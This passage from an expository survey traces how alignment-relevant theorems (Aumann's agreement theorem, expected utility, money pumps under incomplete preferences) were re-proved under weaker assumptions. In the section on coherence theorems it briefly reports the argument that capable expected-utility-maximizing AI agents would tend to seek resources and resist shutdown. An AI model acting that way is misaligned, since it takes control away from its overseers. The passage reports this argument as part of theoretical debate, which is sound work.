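# Case Histories of Alignment Theorems Re-derived Under Weaker Assumptions

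## What it means to weaken the assumptions of a theorem

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want and stay under human control. Much of its theory consists of theorems about ideal agents, which have unlimited time to compute, make no mistakes, and have a settled preference between any two options. No AI system or person is like that. Since the 1960s, economists, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have returned to such theorems, removed an unrealistic assumption, and examined what could still be proved.

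A theorem guarantees its conclusion if its premises hold. If a premise fails, the conclusion may or may not hold. For example, every whole number divisible by 4 is even, but a number that isn't divisible by 4 can be even, like 6, or odd, like 7. So it is a mistake to reject a result about ideal agents because no agent is ideal, and also a mistake to apply it to real agents without further argument. Establishing whether the conclusion holds for real agents takes a new proof or a counterexample.

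An idealization, here, is an assumption in a theorem that everyone involved knows to be false, or only roughly true, of real agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists omniscient and fully rational agents alongside frictionless planes and point masses. One idealization that alignment theorists like is unlimited computing power, and *unbounded analysis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), uses the history of chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line, on a computer far larger than anyone could build. A machine beat the world champion 47 years later. Shannon's program was useless in practice, but it showed what kind of work playing chess involves, and someone who can't solve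 a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less. Nobody can run such a solution, however, so mistakes in it survive longer, and it may not generalize to realistic machines.

A nearly ideal agent may not behave nearly as the ideal agent would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes singular limits, cases in physics where a system approaches the ideal but its behaviour does not. Philosophers of science also disagree about whether scientists need to remove idealizations, given that nobody ever arrives at a complete description. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, concede that point but defend removing idealizations in steps. Their main example is Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which ignored relativity. Sommerfeld added relativity, recovered Bohr's model for slow electrons, and predicted fine detail in the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr had missed,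 while still treating the proton as having no inner structure. Bohr's model could also be tested against laboratory measurements, but there are often none for a theorem about ideal agents, so the main check is the second proof, which uses weaker assumptions.

A re-derivation is a new proof of the same conclusion, or a closely similar one, after someone has weakened or removed an assumption. An attempt at one can end in four ways:

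- The conclusion comes back intact.
- A weaker conclusion comes back, for instance one that holds approximately or with high probability where the original held exactly.
- The conclusion comes back through an exchange of assumptions: the old premise goes, and the new proof needs another premise in its place.
- A counterexample or an impossibility proof overturns the conclusion.

A single paper may both swap a premise and weaken the conclusion, and different papers may get different outcomes from the same starting point. A theorem from outside AI, about two people comparing their opinions, illustrates nearly all of these cases.

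### Two people who cannot agree to disagree

Alice and Bob each start with a prior, a probability for every way the world might be. Each then learns something and updates to a posterior. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if Alice and Bob have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they saw different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

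Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than knowing each other's opinions, as an example from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely states of the world, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. Suppose the state is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2 whatever she sees, so Bob knows it. Bob's is 1/3, and Alice knows that because he would see {1, 2, 3} in either state she considers possible. Each therefore knows the other's posterior, and the two differ. But the posteriors aren't common knowledge, because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his. He can't rule out state 3, where she wouldn't know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

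The proof is short (Aumann called it mathematically trivial), and it shows why each premise is needed. Let *P* be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and for which both people always know whether the state is in the set. If it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for the event *A* is *q*, then her posterior is *q* at every state in *P*. Averaging over everything she might have seen within *P* gives *p*(*A* | *P*) = *q*. By the same reasoning, Bob's posterior also equals *p*(*A* | *P*), so the two posteriors are equal. The proof uses common knowledge to keep each posterior constant across *P*, and the common prior to ensure that *p*(*A* | *P*) is the same for both people.

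### Agreement without common knowledge

Real people never check an infinite chain of "I know that you know", but they do talk, and in the four-state example talking is enough for Alice and Bob to agree. Alice announces 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. Alice then announces 1/2 again. Bob can now rule out state 3, because in that state Alice would by now know the state and would have said 0, so he moves to 1/2.

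John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis had shown in 1982 that with finitely many states such a conversation always ends in exact agreement, but they gave no useful limit on how long it takes. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), supplied one. If the two people take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most

1 / (δε²)

messages their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Agreement to within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages. Agreement to within 0.05 with probability 0.95 takes at most 8,000. The surprising part is what the formula leaves out, namely how much the two people know. It is the same bound for people with ten relevant facts between them and people with ten billion.

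The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all the states the prior allows. Learning more never lowers this average, because better-informed estimates are more spread out. While the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, every message raises the average by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average can't exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson showed that replacing the real-number messages with two-bit ones ("high", "low" or "medium") gives a bound of the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the unlimited information a real number can carry.

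A conversation can therefore replace the assumption of common knowledge, but the conclusion weakens from certain and exact agreement to probable and approximate agreement. Exact agreement in every case may require the two agents to tell each other everything they know. Aaronson also weakened the assumption of unlimited computation. Agents with limited computing power can imitate the conversation so well that an observer could hardly tell the difference. The computation required doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it does grow exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/4, this already puts a number like 262,144 in the exponent, and Aaronson did not think the procedure practical.

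Another way to relax the premise is to require only approximate common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) uses two error terms. The first, *a*, is how far the situation is from one that both people can recognize. The second, *b*, is how often the supposedly shared fact is false in that situation. If 3*a* + 2*b* ≤ 1, the two people's posteriors differ by at most (2*a* + *b*)/(1 + *a*). With both errors at 5 percent, the gap is at most about 0.14. This bound goes to zero as the errors do.

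### Agreement without a common prior

The other premise, the common prior, is harder to give up. Suppose Alice's prior for rain tomorrow is 0.9, Bob's is 0.1, and neither has any evidence. After they tell each other their probabilities, their posteriors are common knowledge but are still 0.9 and 0.1. Aumann's theorem therefore fails without a common prior. More talking won't help, since neither has any evidence to share.

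Aaronson initially expected the length of the conversation to explain why honest people go on disagreeing. After proving that it doesn't, he blamed the assumption of a common prior, arguing that it is "not a useful idealization" for understanding disagreement. Aumann's paper cites the opposite view, defended by the game theorist John Harsanyi, that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference must come from different information. Neither theorem settles this dispute about what rationality requires.

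Later papers recover parts of the result without assuming a common prior. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman measures how far a situation is from having one. If that distance is *d*, two people betting against each other cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain *d* times the largest sum at stake, so close priors permit only small open disagreements. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), *N* agents exchange messages until their remaining uncertainty is compatible with a common prior, then start Aaronson's procedure. This takes on the order of *N*²*D* + *N*⁷/(δε)² messages in total, where *D* limits how many situations each agent can tell apart. Because the first term grows with *D*, the bound loses the main advantage of Aaronson's, which does not depend on how much there is to know. The method also requires the agents to have private information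 they can exchange, which Alice and Bob in the rain example do not have.

The most complete repair replaces the common prior with calibration. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes nothing about priors. Two parties, such as a doctor and a diagnostic model, discuss a new case every day and learn the true answer at the end of each day. Calibration requires that on the days when one party says 0.9 right after the other has said some particular number, the outcomes average 0.9. When both parties meet this condition over a long enough run, they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which is the same bound as Aaronson's. Calibration can stand in for the common prior because it limits how long the parties can keep disagreeing. If Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day and Bob gives it 0.1, at least one of them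 fails the condition, because it can't rain on both 90% and 10% of days.

Calibration is much easier to meet than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that meets it. But calibration requires repeated predictions and feedback on their outcomes. For a single conversation, their guarantee again assumes two Bayesians with a shared prior, and for a dispute about a one-time event with no feedback, agreement still rests on Aumann's original assumptions. The common prior therefore can't simply be dropped, though in some settings another assumption can replace it.

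### Terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning

In theorems about AI agents, a policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) allows a policy to be random and to depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time, with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent sees only a noisy and incomplete signal of the state.

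The reward function gives a number to each state or action. The agent's task is usually to make the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. Reinforcement learning is the practice of training an agent with such rewards. Training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that the agent ends up wanting that reward, and Levine notes that it often doesn't, especially when it meets conditions unlike those of its training.

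In decision theory, a utility function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. An option with a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 60, so an expected utility maximizer chooses it over a guaranteed 50.

The traditional arguments that an agent should be like that rest on the losses it could otherwise suffer. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than at the start. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. If they start with the banana, they will pay a cent to swap it for the apple, another to swap that for the cherry, and a third to get the banana back. The equivalent for beliefs is a Dutch book,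 a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be happy to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, which means spending $1.20 to collect exactly $1.

Corrigibility is a topic in alignment research proper. An agent is corrigible if it lets humans correct it or shut it down and does not try to undermine their efforts.

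### The ten cases

Ten case histories follow, in the order in which someone first dropped the assumption in question, from 1962 to 2026, each carried up to the present. They concern:

- expected utility and money pumps, without the assumption that an agent can rank any two options;
- expected utility and money pumps, without a fixed set of outcomes;
- probability, for reasoners who do not know every logical consequence of what they believe;
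- ideal Bayesian agents, once they are part of the environment they reason about;
- cooperation and trust between programs, without unlimited time to search for proofs;
- the off-switch game, a model of a robot deciding whether to let a human turn it off, when one of the two falls short of the ideal;
- AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, without unlimited computation for the debaters;
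- theorems about agents seeking power, beyond optimal policies;
- theorems about shutdown, once an agent's preferences may have gaps;
- theorems that capable agents must contain a model of the world.

Each of the ten cases starts from a formal result about how ideal agents behave or how people could control them. Each result relied on an assumption that is plainly untrue of real agents, and someone later published work without that assumption. Requiring published follow-up work biases the sample, because it excludes theorems whose idealizations nobody has tried to remove and failed attempts that were never published.

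## Expected utility and money pumps without complete preferences

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. It therefore either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
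- Transitivity: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who would like an extra dollar but wouldn't run any risk of death for it, however small, violates this axiom.
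- Independence: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it also prefers a chance of *X* to an equal chance of *Y*, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds *X* at least as good as *Y* exactly when

Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *q*(*o*)*u*(*o*),

where *p*(*o*) and *q*(*o*) are the probabilities of outcome *o* in *X* and in *Y*. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

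The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, it compares that outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst, raising the chance of the best from 0 to 1. The agent prefers the outcome at the start and the gamble at the end. By completeness and continuity, the agent is indifferent at some probability in between, and that probability is the outcome's utility. Independence then ensures that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

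In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalized the whole argument for finite sets of outcomes in the proof checker Lean, which verified every step. The conclusion therefore follows from the axioms, so any remaining dispute is about the axioms themselves. Li calls completeness an idealization, since people sometimes find options hard to compare.

### A set of utility functions in place of one

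In 1962 Aumann dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He found the others plausible as ideals, even if they may misdescribe real people, but he saw no reason why a rational person must be able to rank two lotteries that they will never face or can't think through. In his example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the percentages are reversed. They can't name the exact percentage at which their preference switches.

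Suppose coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. The drinker prefers cocoa to the lottery when the chance of tea is below 40 percent, prefers the lottery when it is above 60 percent, and has no ranking in between. The measuring procedure then fails, because it requires a single probability and these preferences give a range.

Aumann proved that, without completeness, some utility function still gives *X* a higher expected utility than *Y* whenever the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, but the converse no longer holds. For the drinker, such a function could put cocoa at 0.5 or at 0.45. With cocoa at 0.5, a lottery with a 55 percent chance of tea has a higher expected utility than cocoa, although the drinker has no preference between them. We therefore can't recover the drinker's preferences from such a function.

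In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered the two-way theorem by using many utility functions. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds *X* at least as good as *Y* exactly when *every* function in the set gives *X* at least as high an expected utility as *Y*. For the drinker, the set contains every function that gives cocoa a utility between 0.4 and 0.6. If the set has only one function, this is the original theorem. With more than one, the agent may have several best options that it doesn't rank against each other, so its preferences alone no longer determine what it will do.

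These theorems take the probabilities as given. In Anscombe and Aumann's related framework, the agent's probabilities must also be derived from its preferences, and completeness is harder to remove. When Nau (2006) dropped it in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, he got a set of expected utilities in which an outcome's value could depend on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Nau had to strengthen the axiom that keeps an outcome's value the same in every state to recover the familiar kind of result, a set of pairs that each contain one probability function and one utility function.

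### The pump

These are representation theorems, which describe what preferences look like if they satisfy certain axioms. None of them involves losses. Concluding that a capable agent *will* satisfy the axioms requires a separate argument, usually a money pump against agents that violate them.

The money pump for completeness depends on the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it finds neither at least as good as the other. In a single choice, an agent with either attitude might take either option, but the two attitudes respond differently when one option gets slightly better or worse. An agent that is indifferent between two ten-dollar bills will prefer either one if a cent is added to it. A drinker with a preferential gap between cocoa and an even chance of coffee or tea might still be undecided after a one-cent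 discount on the cocoa.

Some critics deny that such gaps exist. They think the agent is nearly indifferent and overlooks a difference too small to notice, much as someone might treat a dollar as equal to a dollar plus a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of another. That could explain a gap that disappears when one option is improved by two cents. It doesn't explain well why someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown would still be torn after a substantial raise in one of the salaries.

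Now let *A* be the cocoa, *B* the even gamble, and *A*− the cocoa with a cent to pay. Suppose a cent is worth 0.01 to the drinker. Two of the drinker's utility functions, the ones at the ends of the range, are enough to follow the trades (the options *A*−− and *B*− come in later):

| | *A*: cocoa | *A*−: cocoa, less a cent | *A*−−: cocoa, less two cents | *B*: gamble | *B*−: gamble, less a cent |
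|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value for cocoa | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Highest value for cocoa | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The drinker starts with *A*, and a trader offers *B* for it. One function ranks *B* above *A* and the other ranks *A* above *B*, so the drinker has no preference and may accept. The trader then offers *A*− for *B*. The first function ranks *B* above *A*− and the second ranks *A*− above *B*, so the drinker again has no preference and may accept. The drinker now has *A*−, which is worse than *A* on every function in the set, and the trader is a cent richer. If the drinker had complete preferences and were indifferent between *A* and *B*, the drinker would have refused the second trade, because *B* would have been better than *A*−.

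This pump is weaker than the one in the introduction, where the fruit lover had circular preferences (apple over banana, banana over cherry, cherry over apple) and wanted every trade. The drinker has no objection to either trade, but could also stop after the first with *B*, in which case the trader has swapped a gamble for a cocoa and gained nothing. Decision theorists call a pump forcing if the agent's preferences require it to go along at each step, so the two-step pump against incomplete preferences is non-forcing.

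### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to turn the money pump against incomplete preferences into a forcing one. The book defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality, but its arguments for transitivity, continuity and full-strength independence all assume that completeness has already been established.

Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if it works on an agent that knows every offer in advance and can reason backward from the last one, since losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. An agent with this foresight can avoid the standard pump against cyclic preferences, so he uses another. Suppose the fruit lover has an apple. The first offer is to pay a cent and keep it. If they refuse, they are offered a banana, and if they refuse that too, a cherry.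 They know they would accept the cherry, since they prefer it to an apple. The second choice is therefore between the banana and the cherry, and they would take the banana. This means the first choice is between the apple less a cent and the banana, so they pay the cent, although they could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

With incomplete preferences, backward reasoning fails at the first gap, because the agent's preferences don't determine what it will choose there. Gustafsson argues instead that the drinker should never have made the first trade. Trading *A* for *B* and then *B* for *A*− amounts to paying for what one could have kept, which is irrational. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences aren't, then one of the choices must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second *A* is gone and the drinker has no preference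 between the two remaining options. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what happens afterwards, the first trade is irrational even if the drinker would have gone on to keep *B*. A rational agent with preferential gaps therefore won't give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

Caution protects the drinker from the two-step pump, but a trader can exploit the caution with a longer one. The drinker has *A* and knows that up to four offers are coming:

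1. Take *A*− and stop.
2. Failing that, take *A*−− and stop.
3. Failing that, take *B* and stop.
4. Failing that, choose between *B*− and *A*.

At the fourth offer the drinker has no preference and might take either option. At the third, going on might lead to *B*−, which is worse than *B*, and can't lead to anything the drinker prefers to *B*, so a cautious drinker takes *B*. The second offer is then effectively a choice between *A*−− and *B*, and the drinker might take either. At the first offer, going on might therefore lead to *A*−−, which is worse than *A*−, or to *B*, which isn't better. The cautious drinker takes *A*− and has paid a cent for a cocoa that was available for free by refusing all four offers, including *B*−.

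This pump is forcing if all ten of the premises Gustafsson lists hold. One is that such a series of offers is possible. Another is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however unlikely. The most contested is decision-tree separability, the premise that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it passed up earlier.

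He also answers the complaint that no limited mind could rank every pair of lotteries. A calculator uses a procedure to add any two numbers, so it doesn't need to store every sum. Similarly, completeness requires only that the agent *would* arrive at a ranking if it compared the two lotteries. This is a fair answer for options that nobody has thought about yet, but it doesn't apply to the drinker, who has compared the cocoa and the gamble and found no ranking.

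### A policy that blocks the pump

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent defend itself against money pumps by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down.

In the two-step pump, the drinker who trades *A* for *B* has turned down *A*. The policy therefore rules out *A*−, and the drinker keeps *B*. In the four-step pump, a drinker who refuses the first offer, *A*−, can't accept the second, *A*−−. If the drinker then refuses *B*, the policy rules out *B*− at the end, and the drinker keeps *A*. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to *A* or *B*, so the drinker has no reason to pay as a precaution.

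A rule like this would be of little use if it made the agent act against its own preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down *X* and must now choose between *Y* and *Z*. The rule requires *Z* because *Y* is worse than *X*, but the agent prefers *Y* to *Z*. By transitivity, *X* is also better than *Z*, so everything the agent could get by turning down *X* was worse than *X*. An agent that foresaw this would have taken *X* and never reached this choice. Thornley notes that the argument extends to larger decision trees and relies on three assumptions: strict preferences are transitive, the agent knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backward from them.

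Cyclic preferences fail this test. The fruit lover in the introduction trades a banana for an apple and is then offered a cherry for the apple. The fruit lover prefers the cherry to the apple, but the policy forbids the trade because the fruit lover also prefers the banana, already given up, to the cherry. Unlike someone with incomplete preferences, someone with cyclic preferences can escape the pump only by acting against a preference.

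Gustafsson had considered this kind of defence the year before, as the last of six ways an agent might avoid pumps by sticking to a plan. He concedes that it never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and that it would defeat his argument if it were a requirement of rationality. But he can't see why it would be one. At the fourth offer, the drinker's only reason for avoiding *B*− was that *B* was better, and *B* is no longer available, so letting it influence the choice would mean caring about a sunk cost.

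This is a dispute about decision-tree separability, which the policy violates because what the drinker does at the fourth offer depends on what happened at the third. Neither side has proved its position on that principle, but for predictions about AI the two sides don't need equally strong claims. Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are irrational. To predict that a capable AI system will have complete preferences, someone would have to show that it will not follow such a policy, even though the system loses nothing by its own preferences in following it and avoids every such pump. The policy does have the drawback that the agent must keep track of the options it has turned down, which an expected utility maximizer can forget.

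### Coherence theorems and the case for AI risk

The wider argument began with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from only an agent's avoidance of vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made it well known. He described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all support the same conclusion, that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. According to the argument, a sufficiently capable AI system won't do that, so it will look like an expected utility maximizer, and such agents tend to want resources and to resist being shut down.

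In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered an alternative that doesn't assume completeness. He describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni and mushrooms to one with either topping alone, and prefers either topping to plain cheese, but won't swap one single-topping pizza for the other. No utility function describes this agent, but a committee of two does, in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. He argues that over finitely many options, any preferences without cycles can be represented by a committee that requires unanimity. The number of members in the smallest such committee is called the order dimension of the preferences.

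The committee plays the same role as the set of utility functions in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, with the added rule that the agent keeps what it has when the members disagree. That rule alone stops the two-step pump, because one member vetoes the first trade. Wentworth gave the real example of financial markets, which are very hard to exploit. Yet a market generally has no utility function of its own, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is spread among the participants. He left the case of uncertain outcomes open.

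Thornley's post was a more direct attack. Thornley went through the theorems that people had cited and found none showing that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximizer or be liable to choose dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Omohundro had overlooked the assumption that preferences are complete.

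The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to showing that any agent that avoids dominated policies must maximize expected utility. It concerns an agent that makes an observation and then acts, with each possible policy scored in every circumstance the agent might face. As Thornley states the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances. The proof treats each policy as a point, with one coordinate per circumstance, and finds a flat surface that separates the available policies from everything that would dominate the chosen one. The tilt of that surface gives the probabilities. But representing a policy as a point requires a single numerical score for each of its results, and an agent with preferential gaps doesn't assign such scores. The theorem therefore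 assumes completeness and can't be used to establish it.

Several commenters objected. One called the title plainly wrong, found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system without it. Another said that every theorem has premises and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for any switch between two states of the world. If no series of switches can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof, but it only rules out cycles, which is well short of establishing expected utility. As the commenter had pointed out, an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Thornley and the commenter ended up agreeing on what the theorems establish but not on whether anyone had misdescribed them.

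Yudkowsky proposed to fill the gap in the argument with a money pump. Wherever the agent has no preference, he argued, a trader can swap its goods in whichever direction completes a cycle, and the agent won't object. Combining this with the complete class theorem would give a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that his policy prevents this. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer and isn't dominated either. He noted that a rock can't be dominated, but only because it has no preferences. Another commenter suggested an agent that wants apples and bananas, prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as many of both and more of one, and follows Thornley's policy. Yudkowsky objected that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, not only if it loses money. The rest of the debate has largely been about this stronger standard.

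Thornley also qualified his defence, which requires the agent to know the offers in advance. That requirement is reasonable for judging whether the agent's preferences are irrational, but he had become less sure that it is reasonable for predicting how advanced AI systems will behave. Suppose an agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, and has a gap between *A* and *C*. It might choose *C* over *A*, and then unexpectedly get the chance to pay to upgrade to *B* and pay again to upgrade to *A*. He granted that such pumps may give real agents a reason to have transitive preferences.

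### Gains from agreement

Wentworth and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already discussed free money, in a conversation that Soares (2023) reconstructs in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Both accept that an agent that can't be money-pumped doesn't necessarily have a utility function, and that the implication also requires the agent never to pass up a certain gain.

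Wentworth's example of a system that passes up a gain is a market with two participants. In the first trade on offer, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Had they accepted both, Alice would have been two peppers ahead and Bob no worse off. Soares replied that sufficiently intelligent participants would accept both trades, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper. If they couldn't trade with each other, they could still agree in advance on which offers to accept. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the market's next offer is "Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1" or the same offer with the roles swapped. If they would veto either offer, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

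In June 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell used this reasoning against Wentworth's own earlier post. Their *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences chooses dominated strategies and gains by completing its preferences. The coin toss shows how that could work. A committee that has agreed to accept both offers behaves as if it maximized the sum of Alice's dollars and Bob's, which is a single utility function. More generally, if the agent can randomize, any policy that no other policy dominates on the members' expected utilities also maximizes some weighted sum of them, by the same separating-surface argument that proves the complete class theorem. The agent's preferences need not have changed, since for many different weights there is a policy that would have served equally well. The next dispute was over whether choosing one such policy amounts to completing the preferences.

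### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) aims to show that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated strategies. It calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. An agent that is both is invulnerable. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first identifies the plans that are acceptable to it now, roughly those that are no worse than any other available plan. It then chooses one that no other acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. Because this second step only selects among acceptable plans, the agent never acts against a preference.

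The theorems cover agents with different amounts of foresight:

- An agent that looks only at the present choice is safe from forcing pumps when there is no uncertainty.
- An agent that picks its favourite plan and reconsiders at each step is opportunistic. Under uncertainty, this holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- For an agent that reasons backward from its own future choices, the result holds without that restriction.

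The results don't require full transitivity, only that the preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. They also require stable preferences and a finite decision tree, and they apply only to agents that use the rule. Under these conditions, Petersen has proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, which contradicts Wentworth and Lorell's claim in its general form. This holds in the coin toss too, where the rule excludes vetoing both offers because that is worse for Alice and for Bob than accepting both.

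The remaining worry is that the rule implicitly completes the agent's preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling. As the agent makes more choices, the set of options it is free to choose might shrink until it behaves like an expected utility maximizer. When the agent knows the whole decision tree, the reply is a conceptual argument. A mule might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it doesn't follow that it preferred the hay all along, because another time it might go for the water.

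When the tree turns out to be larger than the agent thought, trammelling does occur. A drinker who has given up cocoa for the gamble and is unexpectedly offered cocoa less a cent has to refuse it, though the two are unranked. Petersen proves a limit on this for options that can be sorted into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class and no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. Such a sorting exists only if comparability is transitive, which is a demanding condition. The drinker can rank cocoa against cocoa less fifty cents, and cocoa less fifty cents against the gamble, but not cocoa against the gamble. The bound therefore doesn't apply to gaps that enough money would close, but it does apply to absolute gaps, like those in Thornley's proposal for AI systems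 that don't resist shutdown.

Wentworth disagreed in the comments on Petersen's post, arguing that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start. At time zero the agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. He thought the preferences that matter for controlling AI systems are those revealed by the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't help that the agent could have picked a different plan. Petersen answered that an agent that picks *B* from a set today might pick something else from the same set tomorrow, which no complete strict ranking allows. He also asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, as opposed to its imagined committee members, would strictly prefer to make. Wentworth's own claim was that an agent with incomplete preferences would commit itself in whatever way its committee members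 would agree to, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics.

### The claim about training

The philosopher Adam Bales reached a similar verdict to Thornley's in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). He set out in detail the argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI.

People who still expect capable agents to maximize expected utility now tend to rely on a different argument. They argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is an equally capable one with complete preferences, which is often simpler because it needs no special rule to avoid money pumps. They conclude that if developers search for the most powerful agent without much understanding of how it works, they will probably get something close to an agent with complete preferences.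 Thornley said that this could well be right. He wanted to refute the claim that the threat of money pumps will drive a powerful agent to become an expected utility maximizer if it doesn't start out as one.

Thornley's claim can be settled by proof, and his policy and Petersen's theorems largely settle it in his favour for agents that know what they will be offered. The claim about training is empirical. Training doesn't necessarily find the simpler design, and nobody in this exchange offered a theorem or an experiment on what kind of preferences it produces. The debate was still going in May 2026, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, cited Petersen's results.

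## Expected utility and money pumps without a fixed set of outcomes

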